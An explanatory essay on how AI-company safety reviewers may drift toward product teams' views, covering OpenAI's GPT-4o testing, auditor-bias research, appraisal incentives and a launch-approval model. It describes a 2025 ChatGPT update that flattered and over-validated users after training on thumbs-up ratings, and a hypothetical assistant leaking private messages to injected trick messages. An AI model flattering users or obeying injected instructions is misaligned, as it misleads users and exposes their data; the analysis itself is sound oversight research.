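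Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. A representative of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, the representative and company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

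The fallback was a real safeguard because it let the leaders act on a bad result without cancelling the launch. But it also meant OpenAI planned to keep the launch date even if the tests went badly. The fallback could help only if somebody recognised a problem in time, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and none of the people quoted named a danger that the tests had missed. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI that February, had noticed a wider pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. OpenAI can postpone a release, as it did with Astra as part of its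 August 2026 slowdown (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### The update that users liked

In the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, the choice of measurements was a bigger problem than time. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had come from consumer technology companies, and in early 2023 OpenAI hired a firm to track how often people used the chatbot. "This was controversial at the time," Turley recalled. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

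OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed the update. OpenAI ran automated evaluations of ability and behaviour, had experienced staff try the model in "vibe checks", ran safety evaluations, and then tested the update on a small number of users. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) more to track overall progress than to stop a release.

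The sycophancy probably arose during training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company then tested the model partly by asking whether users liked it. Since people often like to hear that they are right, this test was likely to repeat the mistake made in training.

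One candidate, known internally as HH, did best with users, who preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told the Times. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off, validated people too readily and did too much to keep them talking. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the worry on Slack never became a formal finding.

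OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It finished releasing the update, HH, on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Sam Altman said that the version it restored, from late March, was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back any further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

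OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company watches whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. But in research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more, but it does make a high return rate poor evidence that users are doing well.

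After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this on testers' impressions alone if necessary, even when user tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. GPT-5, which followed in August, flattered users less, and outside experts judged it safer. In October, however, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promises, but the company now had a goal, with a deadline, based on a measure similar to the one that had favoured HH.

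### Did the staff adopt the dates and metrics?

In both cases, dates and metrics took precedence over people's judgment, but neither case shows that safety staff had adopted those priorities as their own. Employees complained about the single week of testing, and the Model Behavior team objected to HH. That team worked on the product itself and still noticed what the user tests had missed, which is some evidence that working close to a product does not necessarily impair judgment.

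The Preparedness representative comes closest to a possible case of capture. He thought the tests of GPT-4o were adequate, while another of the Post's sources thought the process had failed. He may have come to see the launch as the company's leaders did, or he may have known more about the preparations. He also volunteered that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again," which someone thoroughly captured would be less likely to tell a reporter. Knowing how much time he would have asked for before anyone had set a date would help distinguish between these explanations.

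A tester who had come to see the return rate as a sign of safety would have had no complaint to bring to a reporter. The testers' notes from later launches might show such a change, for example if the testers raised fewer concerns of their own and cited user tests more often. OpenAI has not published any such notes.

### The case for metrics

The same episode also supports the use of metrics. The Model Behavior team had only an impression to set against favourable data. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and if OpenAI had required its models to pass one before launch, the team could have pointed to a failing score. Impressions can also be wrong, since some testers will dislike any change of tone, and a company that hears vague unease before every launch will probably learn to ignore it.

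Counting can also uncover harm that would otherwise go unnoticed. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud and foreign influence operations but did not search conversations for signs of psychological distress. After GPT-5 came out, the safety systems team analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people, which is much harder to dismiss than a few strange emails.

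Because Hanne wrote down her 1% standard in her first week, a colleague can also see that the leak rate later fell from 4% to 1.5% only because she had changed the test. If she had written that the assistant should "resist manipulation well", nobody could tell whether her judgment had changed. To see this, though, the colleague needs the original 300 messages and has to ask why she dropped a third of them.

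## How do embedded staff come to share the team's judgment?

Hanne may have dropped 100 of her trick messages simply because she believed the engineers who called them contrived. Embedded staff can sincerely come to share a team's view through ordinary cooperation, without any threat or reward. The best evidence for this comes from accounting, where researchers have tested whether auditors who feel close to a client are more lenient about its books. For AI safety engineers, the evidence is a handful of essays and news reports, mostly about people who have left.

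### From shared work to a shared view

By the third month Hanne had helped design the confirmation step, so part of the assistant was her own work and a bad launch would embarrass her too. She also began to identify with the team. Identification is the degree to which a person counts a group's successes and failures as their own. A colleague might first have noticed it in Hanne when she started saying "we" about the launch.

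She also depends on the team for most of what she knows. The engineers explain how the assistant works, what attackers usually try and which odd results she can ignore, and she picks up their vocabulary as they do. Once everyone calls the 100 messages "contrived" rather than "rare", a leak on one of them sounds like a fault in the test instead of a fault in the assistant.

Finally, she wants more proof before she objects, because by the eleventh month a delay would take time from forty people she knows. In her first week, they were strangers. She also checks good news less carefully. She and the engineers closely examined the messages that had caused most of the leaks, but nobody looked for messages that were unrealistically easy to resist. Suppose 50 of the remaining 200 were so crude that no real attacker would send them, and the assistant had resisted them all. She could have defended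 dropping those too, but she dropped only the messages whose removal lowered the leak rate. Dropping both sets would leave 3 leaks in 150, or 2%, which is twice her standard.

Psychologists have often found this kind of lopsided checking. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reviews experiments in which people with a stake in a conclusion concentrated on the evidence for it and often gave extra scrutiny to contrary evidence they couldn't ignore. They were generally unaware of doing so, and professional auditors were as vulnerable as anyone else.

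### Moral seduction

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Moore, Tetlock and their co-authors suggested that this happened through "moral seduction", in which pressures on professionals to slant their conclusions build up so gradually that most never notice.

They illustrate this with an imaginary auditor. In the first year, she lets through an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and she overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on her earlier decision. In the third, she approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, she and the client are actively covering up what they did. The first step was a judgment call that an honest auditor might have made, and each later step was easier than admitting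 the previous one was wrong. Hanne took a similar first step when she called 1.5% acceptable, and she will find it awkward to delay the next version for leaking at 1.8%.

The people an auditor answers to also affect her judgment. According to Moore and colleagues, people who must justify themselves to an audience whose views they know tend to move towards those views, often without realising it. They think more self-critically when they respect the audience but don't know what it wants to hear. Hanne is in the first position, because she knows what her host team hopes to read.

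The four-year story is a hypothesis about Enron's auditors that would be hard to confirm from documents. At hearings in 2000, members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, looked for an email or memo proving that an auditor had knowingly slanted an audit. Lobbyists for the accounting firms replied that there was no evidence of a single tainted audit. Moore and his co-authors point out that an auditor with an unconscious bias would never write such a memo. They are right, but the same argument could be used to defend a baseless accusation, so the theory needs support from experiments.

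### Does taking a side change private estimates?

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. Nine later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Auditors assigned to the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. The difference was statistically significant but modest, at a little over a third of the typical spread between individual auditors.

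The auditors met no client and didn't have to justify their answers to anyone, so a sentence on a page was enough to produce the difference. They also had reasons to be strict. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Asking auditors for their own valuation before they judged the company's had no significant effect, although Moore and his co-authors had suspected that people approve someone else's slanted figures more readily than they produce slanted figures themselves.

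A second experiment tested whether people believe their slanted judgments. The researchers put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each, and gave everyone the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the advisers wrote down an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. They would earn an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the figure chosen by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The panel valued the company at $14 million, while the sellers' advisers put it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

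Most of the advisers seem to have believed their estimates, since any who were only pretending to agree with the client would have had every reason to stop in private. They knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

Some advisers received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and others the chance of more work from the client. How they were paid had no significant effect on their private estimates. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, all advisers received the same fee but their closeness to the client varied. Some never met the client, some sat beside the client but only exchanged paperwork, and some first chatted with the client for a few minutes about hobbies and home towns. Closeness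 made no significant difference either. The sellers' advisers again gave much higher private estimates than the buyers' advisers, $16.5 million against $11.3 million.

The study can't rule out an effect of money or friendship. Each combination of side and condition had only about nine advisers, too few to detect a moderate effect, and a few minutes of chat is very different from eleven months of lunches. The advisers also had an openly partisan job, whereas the company hired Hanne to be impartial. She is most like them when she answers the launch reviewers' questions on the team's behalf.

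### Auditors who identify with their clients

Knowing a client well can help an auditor understand its business, but American standard-setters listed familiarity as one of five threats to auditors' independence. Bamber and Iyer (2007) studied this problem in terms of identification in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*. Öhman and Svanberg (2015), summarising that work for Swedish readers, report that auditors who identify more with a client are more inclined to accept its accounting uncritically. For *Auditors' identification with their clients*, Svanberg and Öhman (2015) surveyed 141 auditors at smaller Swedish firms. Their results supported the predicted link between identification and giving way to the client, and also linked identification to other lapses in audit quality.

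Identifying with a client also seems to affect how auditors argue. In *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics*, 152 experienced Swedish audit partners imagined a disagreement with their largest client. Those who identified more with the client were more likely to start by conceding or compromising.

Surveys like these can't establish whether identification or agreement came first. An auditor may both identify with a client and agree with it because its accounts have always been honest. Liking a client and wanting it to do well may also be harmless. In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, Herda and Lavelle distinguished commitment to a client from identification, in which auditors define themselves partly by their sense of being one with the client. They found that the two had opposite effects on objectivity. Neidermeyer and colleagues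 (2017) surveyed 198 auditors in Sweden and found that those who saw their clients' leaders as inspiring were less objective. Identification explained only part of this effect, so it doesn't account for all of a client's influence.

A friendly team may influence Hanne more than a bullying one. Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma* describes research in which auditors who felt more affinity for a client proposed smaller corrections to its accounts. Open pressure from the client also led to smaller corrections, but auditors pushed back when the pressure became intense enough to threaten their image of themselves as independent professionals. Hanne's lunches would not threaten that self-image, so they would not provoke the same resistance.

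Experiments give better evidence about cause. In Bauer (2015), *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, auditors who identified more with a client, because they shared its values, agreed more with the accounting it preferred. The effect disappeared when Bauer made them more conscious of their identity as auditors, which also made them more sceptical. The auditors had only just encountered the client, so a short posting would not fully protect Hanne.

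Bauer's result concerns what auditors have in mind at the time, not how strongly they feel about their profession. In the doctoral thesis behind this work, Bauer (2011) found that a stronger professional identity did not by itself reduce agreement with the client, though the second of its two experiments was inconclusive. Hanne may be deeply committed to safety but not be thinking as a safety engineer when she reads her results among people waiting to launch.

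Internal auditors resemble Hanne more closely than outside auditors do, because they work for the organisation they check. Burt and Libby (2021) tested them in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Organizational identity, professional identity salience and internal auditors’ assessments*. Those who identified strongly with their organisation judged weaknesses in its controls as more severe when the experiment made their professional identity more salient.

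### Lawyers who got comfortable

Like embedded safety staff, a company's own lawyers must sometimes tell colleagues not to do something. In *Getting (Too) Comfortable*, Langevoort (2011) asks how lawyers at financial firms came to accept risks that contributed to the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Their colleagues wanted them to "get comfortable" with a plan, which meant being willing to say it was lawful and legitimate.

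Langevoort discusses three psychological difficulties. The information is often ambiguous, so an honest lawyer can read it either way. Risks can grow so slowly that no single change seems worth an objection. And people tend to draw the conclusions they want to be true. All three apply to Hanne. It's debatable which messages count as realistic, the leak rate may creep up from one version to the next, and she wants the launch to go well.

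Langevoort also suggests that some styles of thinking may help a lawyer rise in a competitive company. The most influential lawyers might then have been easily reassured all along, without anyone having converted them. In-house lawyers used to take their language and norms from outside lawyers, and he asks whether the reverse had begun to happen. If the home function similarly picked up the word "contrived" from embedded engineers, a colleague there would no longer be an independent check on Hanne's judgment. These are possibilities for others to test, since his article applies existing psychology to the crisis and ends with a research agenda.

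### Are AI safety engineers different?

Auditors have accounting rules that their clients did not write, and a profession that can discipline them. AI safety engineers have nothing as well established, and often apply their employer's own rules. A reminder to think like a safety professional might therefore help Hanne less than a similar reminder helped Bauer's auditors.

She also has more in common with the people she checks. She may have the same degree as the engineers, use the same tools and be qualified to do their jobs. This helps her judge whether an attack is realistic and makes the engineers' explanations easier to follow and test. But it also gives her more reasons to see the engineers as people like her, and Kwak thought bank regulators were easier to influence when they saw bankers that way.

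The strongest reason to expect AI safety staff to resist adopting the product team's judgment is that many believed AI was dangerous before they were hired. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote that many former colleagues there "are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building". *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) gives the example of Evan Hubinger, Benton's former manager, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% and has worked on the problem for almost a decade.

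Others have resigned in alarm after years inside. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. He had been there for three years, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, a job similar to part of Hanne's. He resigned after three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

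Working at an AI company evidently doesn't convert everyone. But these people were describing the dangers of AI or the approach of a whole company, whereas Hanne has to decide whether a particular leak rate is acceptable. Someone can believe that AI may well kill everyone and still be too lenient about the next release, perhaps because its risks seem minor by comparison or because they trust their careful colleagues. We can't tell from Robinson's criticisms whether the judgments in his launch reports had softened over the years.

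Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, describes something closer to conversion. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh argues that biases are especially hard to recognise among intelligent, well-meaning people who share them. Zarkesh already doubted that Anthropic was good for the world, but wrote, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left." Zarkesh adds that people who think of themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. If so, a prior commitment to safety could make conversion easier, since a safety engineer especially needs to believe that her presence makes the product safer.

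In the three months since leaving, Zarkesh had also held hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the media. New contacts can change a person's views just as former colleagues can, so the later opinion isn't automatically the unbiased one.

Ivan Vendrov, who held a junior job at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, doubted that the company's alignment research would work for more powerful models. But his colleagues were brilliant, and he knew that he tended to like his own theories too much. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), he recalls thinking, "I can't win any of the arguments", and deciding that he needed better arguments and stronger evidence. His colleagues may have been right, and he kept his doubts, but he had accepted that he had to prove his case. An engineer in that position may stop objecting long before she changes her mind.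 Vendrov wrote from memory and warns that he remembers the emotional moments best.

Zarkesh and Vendrov were not safety reviewers, and people who leave and publish essays are unusual. The remaining staff may also seem untroubled for reasons other than conversion. A commenter on *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, an online discussion of AI companies, suggests that people with strong views on safety either never apply or feel sidelined and leave.

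A statement written before someone starts the job would be better evidence than a memory. Joe Carlsmith published one in November 2025, about two weeks before he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets out his views on the company and on safety-minded people working at such firms. He also acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives" from his financial stake. If he writes about the same questions after a few years there, readers can compare the two statements and ask what evidence changed any of his views.

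## What changes when a product manager writes the safety reviewer's appraisal?

The product manager who heads Hanne's host team writes her appraisal each year. How well the manager's own year goes depends on the launch Hanne is reviewing. This can make Hanne more lenient even if nobody threatens her or changes her mind, because an ordinary appraisal rewards some of her decisions and overlooks others. Economists have modelled when a reviewer in her position stops being a check, and a field experiment in India measured what happened to pollution audits when the polluters no longer chose and paid the auditors. Neither the models nor the experiment dealt with AI companies.

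### How a year's work becomes a rating

Google introduced its current appraisal system, Googler Reviews and Development, in May 2022. Google tells job applicants that this is how "you and your manager will work on your career and progression". According to Fortune (2023), managers check in with employees during the year and rate each one once, on a scale from "not enough" to "transformative" impact, and promotions happen twice a year.

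Managers draft ratings for their own employees, then hold a calibration meeting to compare drafts and agree on final ratings. People Managing People's *Google Performance Review Guide* explains that this relieves managers of pressure to inflate ratings and gives everyone a shared standard. The employee's own manager still plays a large part in the decision. At Google, according to the careers site Taro, the manager asks colleagues for feedback, summarises it for the calibration committee and sits on that committee. The committee does not see the original comments. An engineer with a low rating is at high risk of a performance improvement plan, a formal warning that can end in dismissal.

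The software company GitLab began handling ratings and promotion nominations together in January 2026, according to *Talent Assessment* in its published employee handbook. Employees assess themselves, and those seeking promotion also need a document making the case for it.

If Hanne's company works in a similar way, her manager will collect comments from the engineers whose launch she might delay, since they know her work best. Three of them may write that she is thorough but slow, and her manager may shorten this to "slow". The other managers at the calibration meeting won't know whether her 100 trick messages were contrived. When she applies for promotion, an engineer of the same grade can write that he shipped a feature to a million people, while the easiest claim for her to make is that she helped to ship it.

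Employees also stand to lose more from a middling rating than before. Google planned to let managers give its "Outstanding Impact" rating to more people from the 2026 pay cycle, HRKatha (2025) reported. SightsIn Plus' *Google and Microsoft Tighten Performance Reviews for 2026* (2026) described both companies as narrowing the rewards for average contributors. These trade-press reports cover whole workforces and don't identify who rates the safety staff. At Boeing, pay and furlough rankings raised a similar concern about engineers who checked aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

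### Why prevented harm earns little credit

A launch has a date and a number of users, but nobody can tell how many private messages Hanne's confirmation step has kept from going to the wrong person.

Suppose a company has three launches in a year, each with a 10% chance of a serious leak. A reviewer who approves all three on time has a 73% chance of reaching her appraisal without an incident (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A careful reviewer delays each launch by two weeks and removes the danger. She has no incidents either, but her delays add up to six weeks. A third reviewer delays three safe launches by the same amount, and her record is identical to the careful reviewer's. Even a fair-minded manager would struggle to tell the second and third reviewers apart, and would probably prefer the first to both.

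The manager could give Hanne credit for problems she found and documented, such as the 12 leaks in her test. That helps, but the head of the host team still has to judge whether those leaks mattered.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that subjective appraisals give workers a reason to agree with their supervisor. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the model. A boss has a rough guess at some number, and an employee can work to get a better estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's estimate only by how close it comes to the boss's own guess. This rewards effort, because a careful estimate will usually be closer to the truth, and so to any reasonable guess, than a careless one. But the employee can also do well by finding out what the boss thinks.

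Hanne's test estimated that real attackers would succeed 4% of the time. If her manager has mentioned over lunch that the rate must be about 1%, a report of 4% may look like poor work, while 1.5% looks competent. Prendergast concluded that firms may do better without incentive pay, because workers then have less reason to be dishonest.

The blog post also raises an objection to the model, in which a boss who wants honest work should hide his opinion until the estimate is in. Real bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions known. The post suggests this is because they have bosses too, who will think less of a manager whose staff disagree with him. Hanne's manager might want her agreement to show at the launch review for the same reason.

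Economists have also disputed how avoidable the problem is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. Prendergast and Topel, in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argued that firms respond to biased supervisors by tying pay less closely to performance and allocating rewards through bureaucratic procedures. Calibration meetings look like one such procedure. They can correct a manager who rates everyone too highly, but they will do little for Hanne if every manager in the room runs a product team.

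### A team that proposes and a reviewer who can refuse

Hanne's power to object might make up for some of this, depending on what the team expects her to do. *Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) showed this with a model in which a trader picks an investment and a risk manager approves or refuses it. The product team can take the trader's role and the safety reviewer the risk manager's.

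Say the team can propose an ambitious launch, in which the assistant sends mail by itself, or a modest one, in which it only drafts mail. Two situations are equally likely. In one, the safeguards work and users want an assistant that acts for them, so only the ambitious launch would succeed. In the other, attackers get past the safeguards, and only the modest launch would succeed. Testing gives the team and the reviewer the same evidence about which situation they are in.

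| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | Probability that the evidence points to the right launch (more than ½) |
| g₁, g₂ | The team's gain if the ambitious launch (g₁) or the modest launch (g₂) goes ahead and succeeds, with g₁ larger than g₂ |
| h₁, h₂ | The reviewer's gain if she approves the ambitious launch (h₁) or the modest launch (h₂) and it succeeds |
| c | The reviewer's cost of approving a launch |
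| F(x) | Probability that c is less than x |

For the risk manager, *c* is the capital that one investment takes away from others. For a safety reviewer, it could be the staff time needed to monitor the product after launch. She learns *c* only after the team has made its proposal. If she refuses, both sides get nothing. If she approves and the launch fails, neither side gains anything and she still loses *c*.

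The difficult case is when the evidence favours the modest launch. If the team proposes it, the launch will succeed with probability μ, so the reviewer expects to gain μh₂. She approves if this is more than *c*, which happens with probability F(μh₂). The team gains g₂ only if she approves and the launch succeeds, so its expected payoff is μF(μh₂)g₂.

The ambitious launch would succeed only if the evidence is misleading, which has probability 1 − μ. The reviewer expects to gain (1 − μ)h₁ and approves with probability F((1 − μ)h₁). The team's expected payoff is then (1 − μ)F((1 − μ)h₁)g₁. It will choose the modest launch, as the evidence recommends, if

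μF(μh₂)g₂ > (1 − μ)F((1 − μ)h₁)g₁.

When the evidence favours the ambitious launch, there is no conflict, because the team already wants it and the reviewer is more likely to approve it.

For example, suppose *c* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so F(x) = x in this range. The evidence is right 70% of the time (μ = 0.7), and a successful ambitious launch is worth four times as much to the team as a successful modest one (g₁ = 4, g₂ = 1). The reviewer gets the same reward for either success (h₁ = h₂ = 0.5). The modest launch then has an expected value to the team of 0.7 × 0.35 × 1 = 0.245, and the ambitious one 0.3 × 0.15 × 4 = 0.18. The team follows the evidence, even though it would much prefer an ambitious success, because the reviewer would approve the ambitious launch only 15% of the time.

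If the head of the host team writes the appraisal and gives the reviewer twice as much credit for a successful ambitious launch (h₁ = 1), she becomes twice as likely to approve it. This raises the launch's value to the team to 0.3 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.36. The modest launch is still worth 0.245, so the team chooses the ambitious one despite the evidence. The reviewer has the same evidence as before and still refuses 70% of the time, but that is no longer enough to deter the team.

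With F(x) = x, the condition can be rearranged to

(μ/(1 − μ))² > (g₁h₁)/(g₂h₂).

When μ is 0.7, the left side is 5.4. The right side is 4 with equal rewards and 8 when the ambitious launch earns double. The check fails once h₁ passes about 0.68, a bonus of just over a third. It also fails with equal rewards if the ambitious launch becomes worth six times as much to the team. If a deadline rushes the test and lowers μ to 0.65, the left side drops to 3.4 and the check fails even with equal rewards. If better evidence raises μ to 0.8, the left side is 16, and the team follows the evidence even when the ambitious launch earns double.

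When a safety reviewer is an effective check, the team does not propose ambitious launches that the evidence does not support, so the reviewer never has to refuse them. A company that judges its reviewers by how many launches they refuse could easily conclude that a good reviewer is useless.

### A favour in place of a bonus

If Hanne's solid reporting line moved to the home function, the product manager would no longer write her appraisal. But the host team could still offer her something, such as the lead's job that opens up in the spring. Landier and colleagues also considered this problem, in which traders offer risk managers lucrative careers in return for lax supervision.

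Suppose the reviewer again gets 0.5 for either success, but the team will also do her a favour worth *w* if she approves the ambitious launch. She now approves it with probability 0.15 + *w*. An approved launch is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to the team, minus *w* for the favour, so the team's expected payoff is (0.15 + *w*)(1.2 − *w*). This is largest when *w* = 0.525. She then approves the launch with probability 0.675, and the team's expected payoff is 0.675 × 0.675, or about 0.456.

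| The reviewer's rewards | Team's payoff, modest launch | Team's payoff, ambitious launch | Team proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for either success | 0.245 | 0.18 | Modest |
| Double for an ambitious success | 0.245 | 0.36 | Ambitious |
| Same for either, plus a favour of 0.525 | 0.245 | 0.456 | Ambitious |

A favour of only 0.07 would be enough to change the outcome. If the team could also offer a favour for the modest launch, that payoff would rise only to about 0.28, so the result would still hold.

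The idea that supervisors and the people they supervise form a coalition against the boss comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985). In one of its examples, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a supervisor inspects a sample and reports to the owner, who cannot see the quality himself. If hidden payments are impossible, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, so that she has no reason to lie, and reward the worker according to her report. If the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, the two do best by agreeing to under-report the faults and share the gain. In this extreme example, the reports become worthless and the owner would not hire a supervisor. Tirole notes that the owner can do better if he later sees some result connected with quality.

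Tirole had mostly non-monetary favours in mind, because a payment would be evidence of the deal. Workers can give their foreman a quiet workshop, affection or respect. Defence contractors hire officials they have dealt with, and can always say they hired them for their talent. A host team that promotes Hanne could truthfully say the same about her. Tirole thought such coalitions were easier to sustain the longer two people worked together, and offered this as one reason organisations move supervisors around or hire outside consultants. His evidence was mostly casual observation and earlier studies, such as one in which the sociologist Michel Crozier found that foremen in French state enterprises usually sided with their workers.

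A supervisor can also do someone a favour by not checking their work. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who stops monitoring in return for a reward. If Hanne agreed not to test whether the assistant deletes the wrong mail, her report could be entirely accurate and still help the team.

### What the launch model leaves out

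The reviewer in the launch model does not care about safety itself. She avoids launches that are likely to fail because she gains nothing from them, and neither she nor the team considers harm to users. A real safety engineer would probably find it harder to approve a launch that the tests had warned against. Landier and colleagues add a term with this effect, a penalty for approving anything the evidence counts against, although in their version the firm imposes it. In the example with the doubled reward, a penalty of 0.1 lowers the ambitious launch from 0.36 to 0.24, just below the modest one. A product company could impose such a penalty by making the reviewer set up additional monitoring before she approves a launch that the tests warned against.

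Other omissions make the model too optimistic. In the model, the reviewer is not penalized for refusing, whereas Hanne's refusal may appear in her appraisal as a failure to work with others. The model also assumes that both sides see the same evidence and cannot change it, but Hanne changed hers by dropping 100 messages. And because the model describes only exchange, it leaves out a reviewer who sincerely comes to believe that the ambitious launch is safe.

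The model also has only one launch. Over several years, a reviewer might refuse early launches to build a reputation for strictness, or approve them to stay on good terms with the team. The reviewer in the model cannot escalate either. If she could take the ambitious proposal to someone above the team, the team would have to persuade or reward that person as well.

### Changing who pays the auditor

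The best evidence that reviewers report differently when they depend on the people they review comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the plant still chose the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, well below the cost of taking the measurements properly.

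The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants, randomly assigning about half to it. They chose an auditor for each plant in that half by lottery and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

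The remaining plants kept the old system, and near the end of the experiment the colleges checked a sample of them as well. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. These false reports were about 80% less common under the new system.

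Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants that had not chosen them, so it is unlikely that the new system merely attracted more honest auditors. Plants also responded to the new system by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

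Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. But it began at the same time for everyone under the new system, so the rise may reflect something else that changed then.

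Hanne's host team decides whether to keep her and what to pay her, as the plants did with their auditors under the old system. The limit on consecutive audits and the threat of losing a licence did not keep the auditors honest under that system. However, many of the auditors were apparently inventing readings, which is much cruder than dropping contrived messages from a real test. A second team can repeat Hanne's 300 messages as easily as the colleges repeated a smoke reading, but no repeat measurement will reveal a danger that neither team thought to look for. The experiment is strong evidence about what people report when their income depends on the answer, but it did not measure what the auditors believed.

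Duflo and colleagues cite a study that is closer to Hanne's situation because it compares two teams in one company. Griffin and Tang (2011) examined a credit rating agency's judgments of securities made from bundles of debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The analysts were not randomly assigned to the teams, so the teams may have differed in other ways.

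### Company shares

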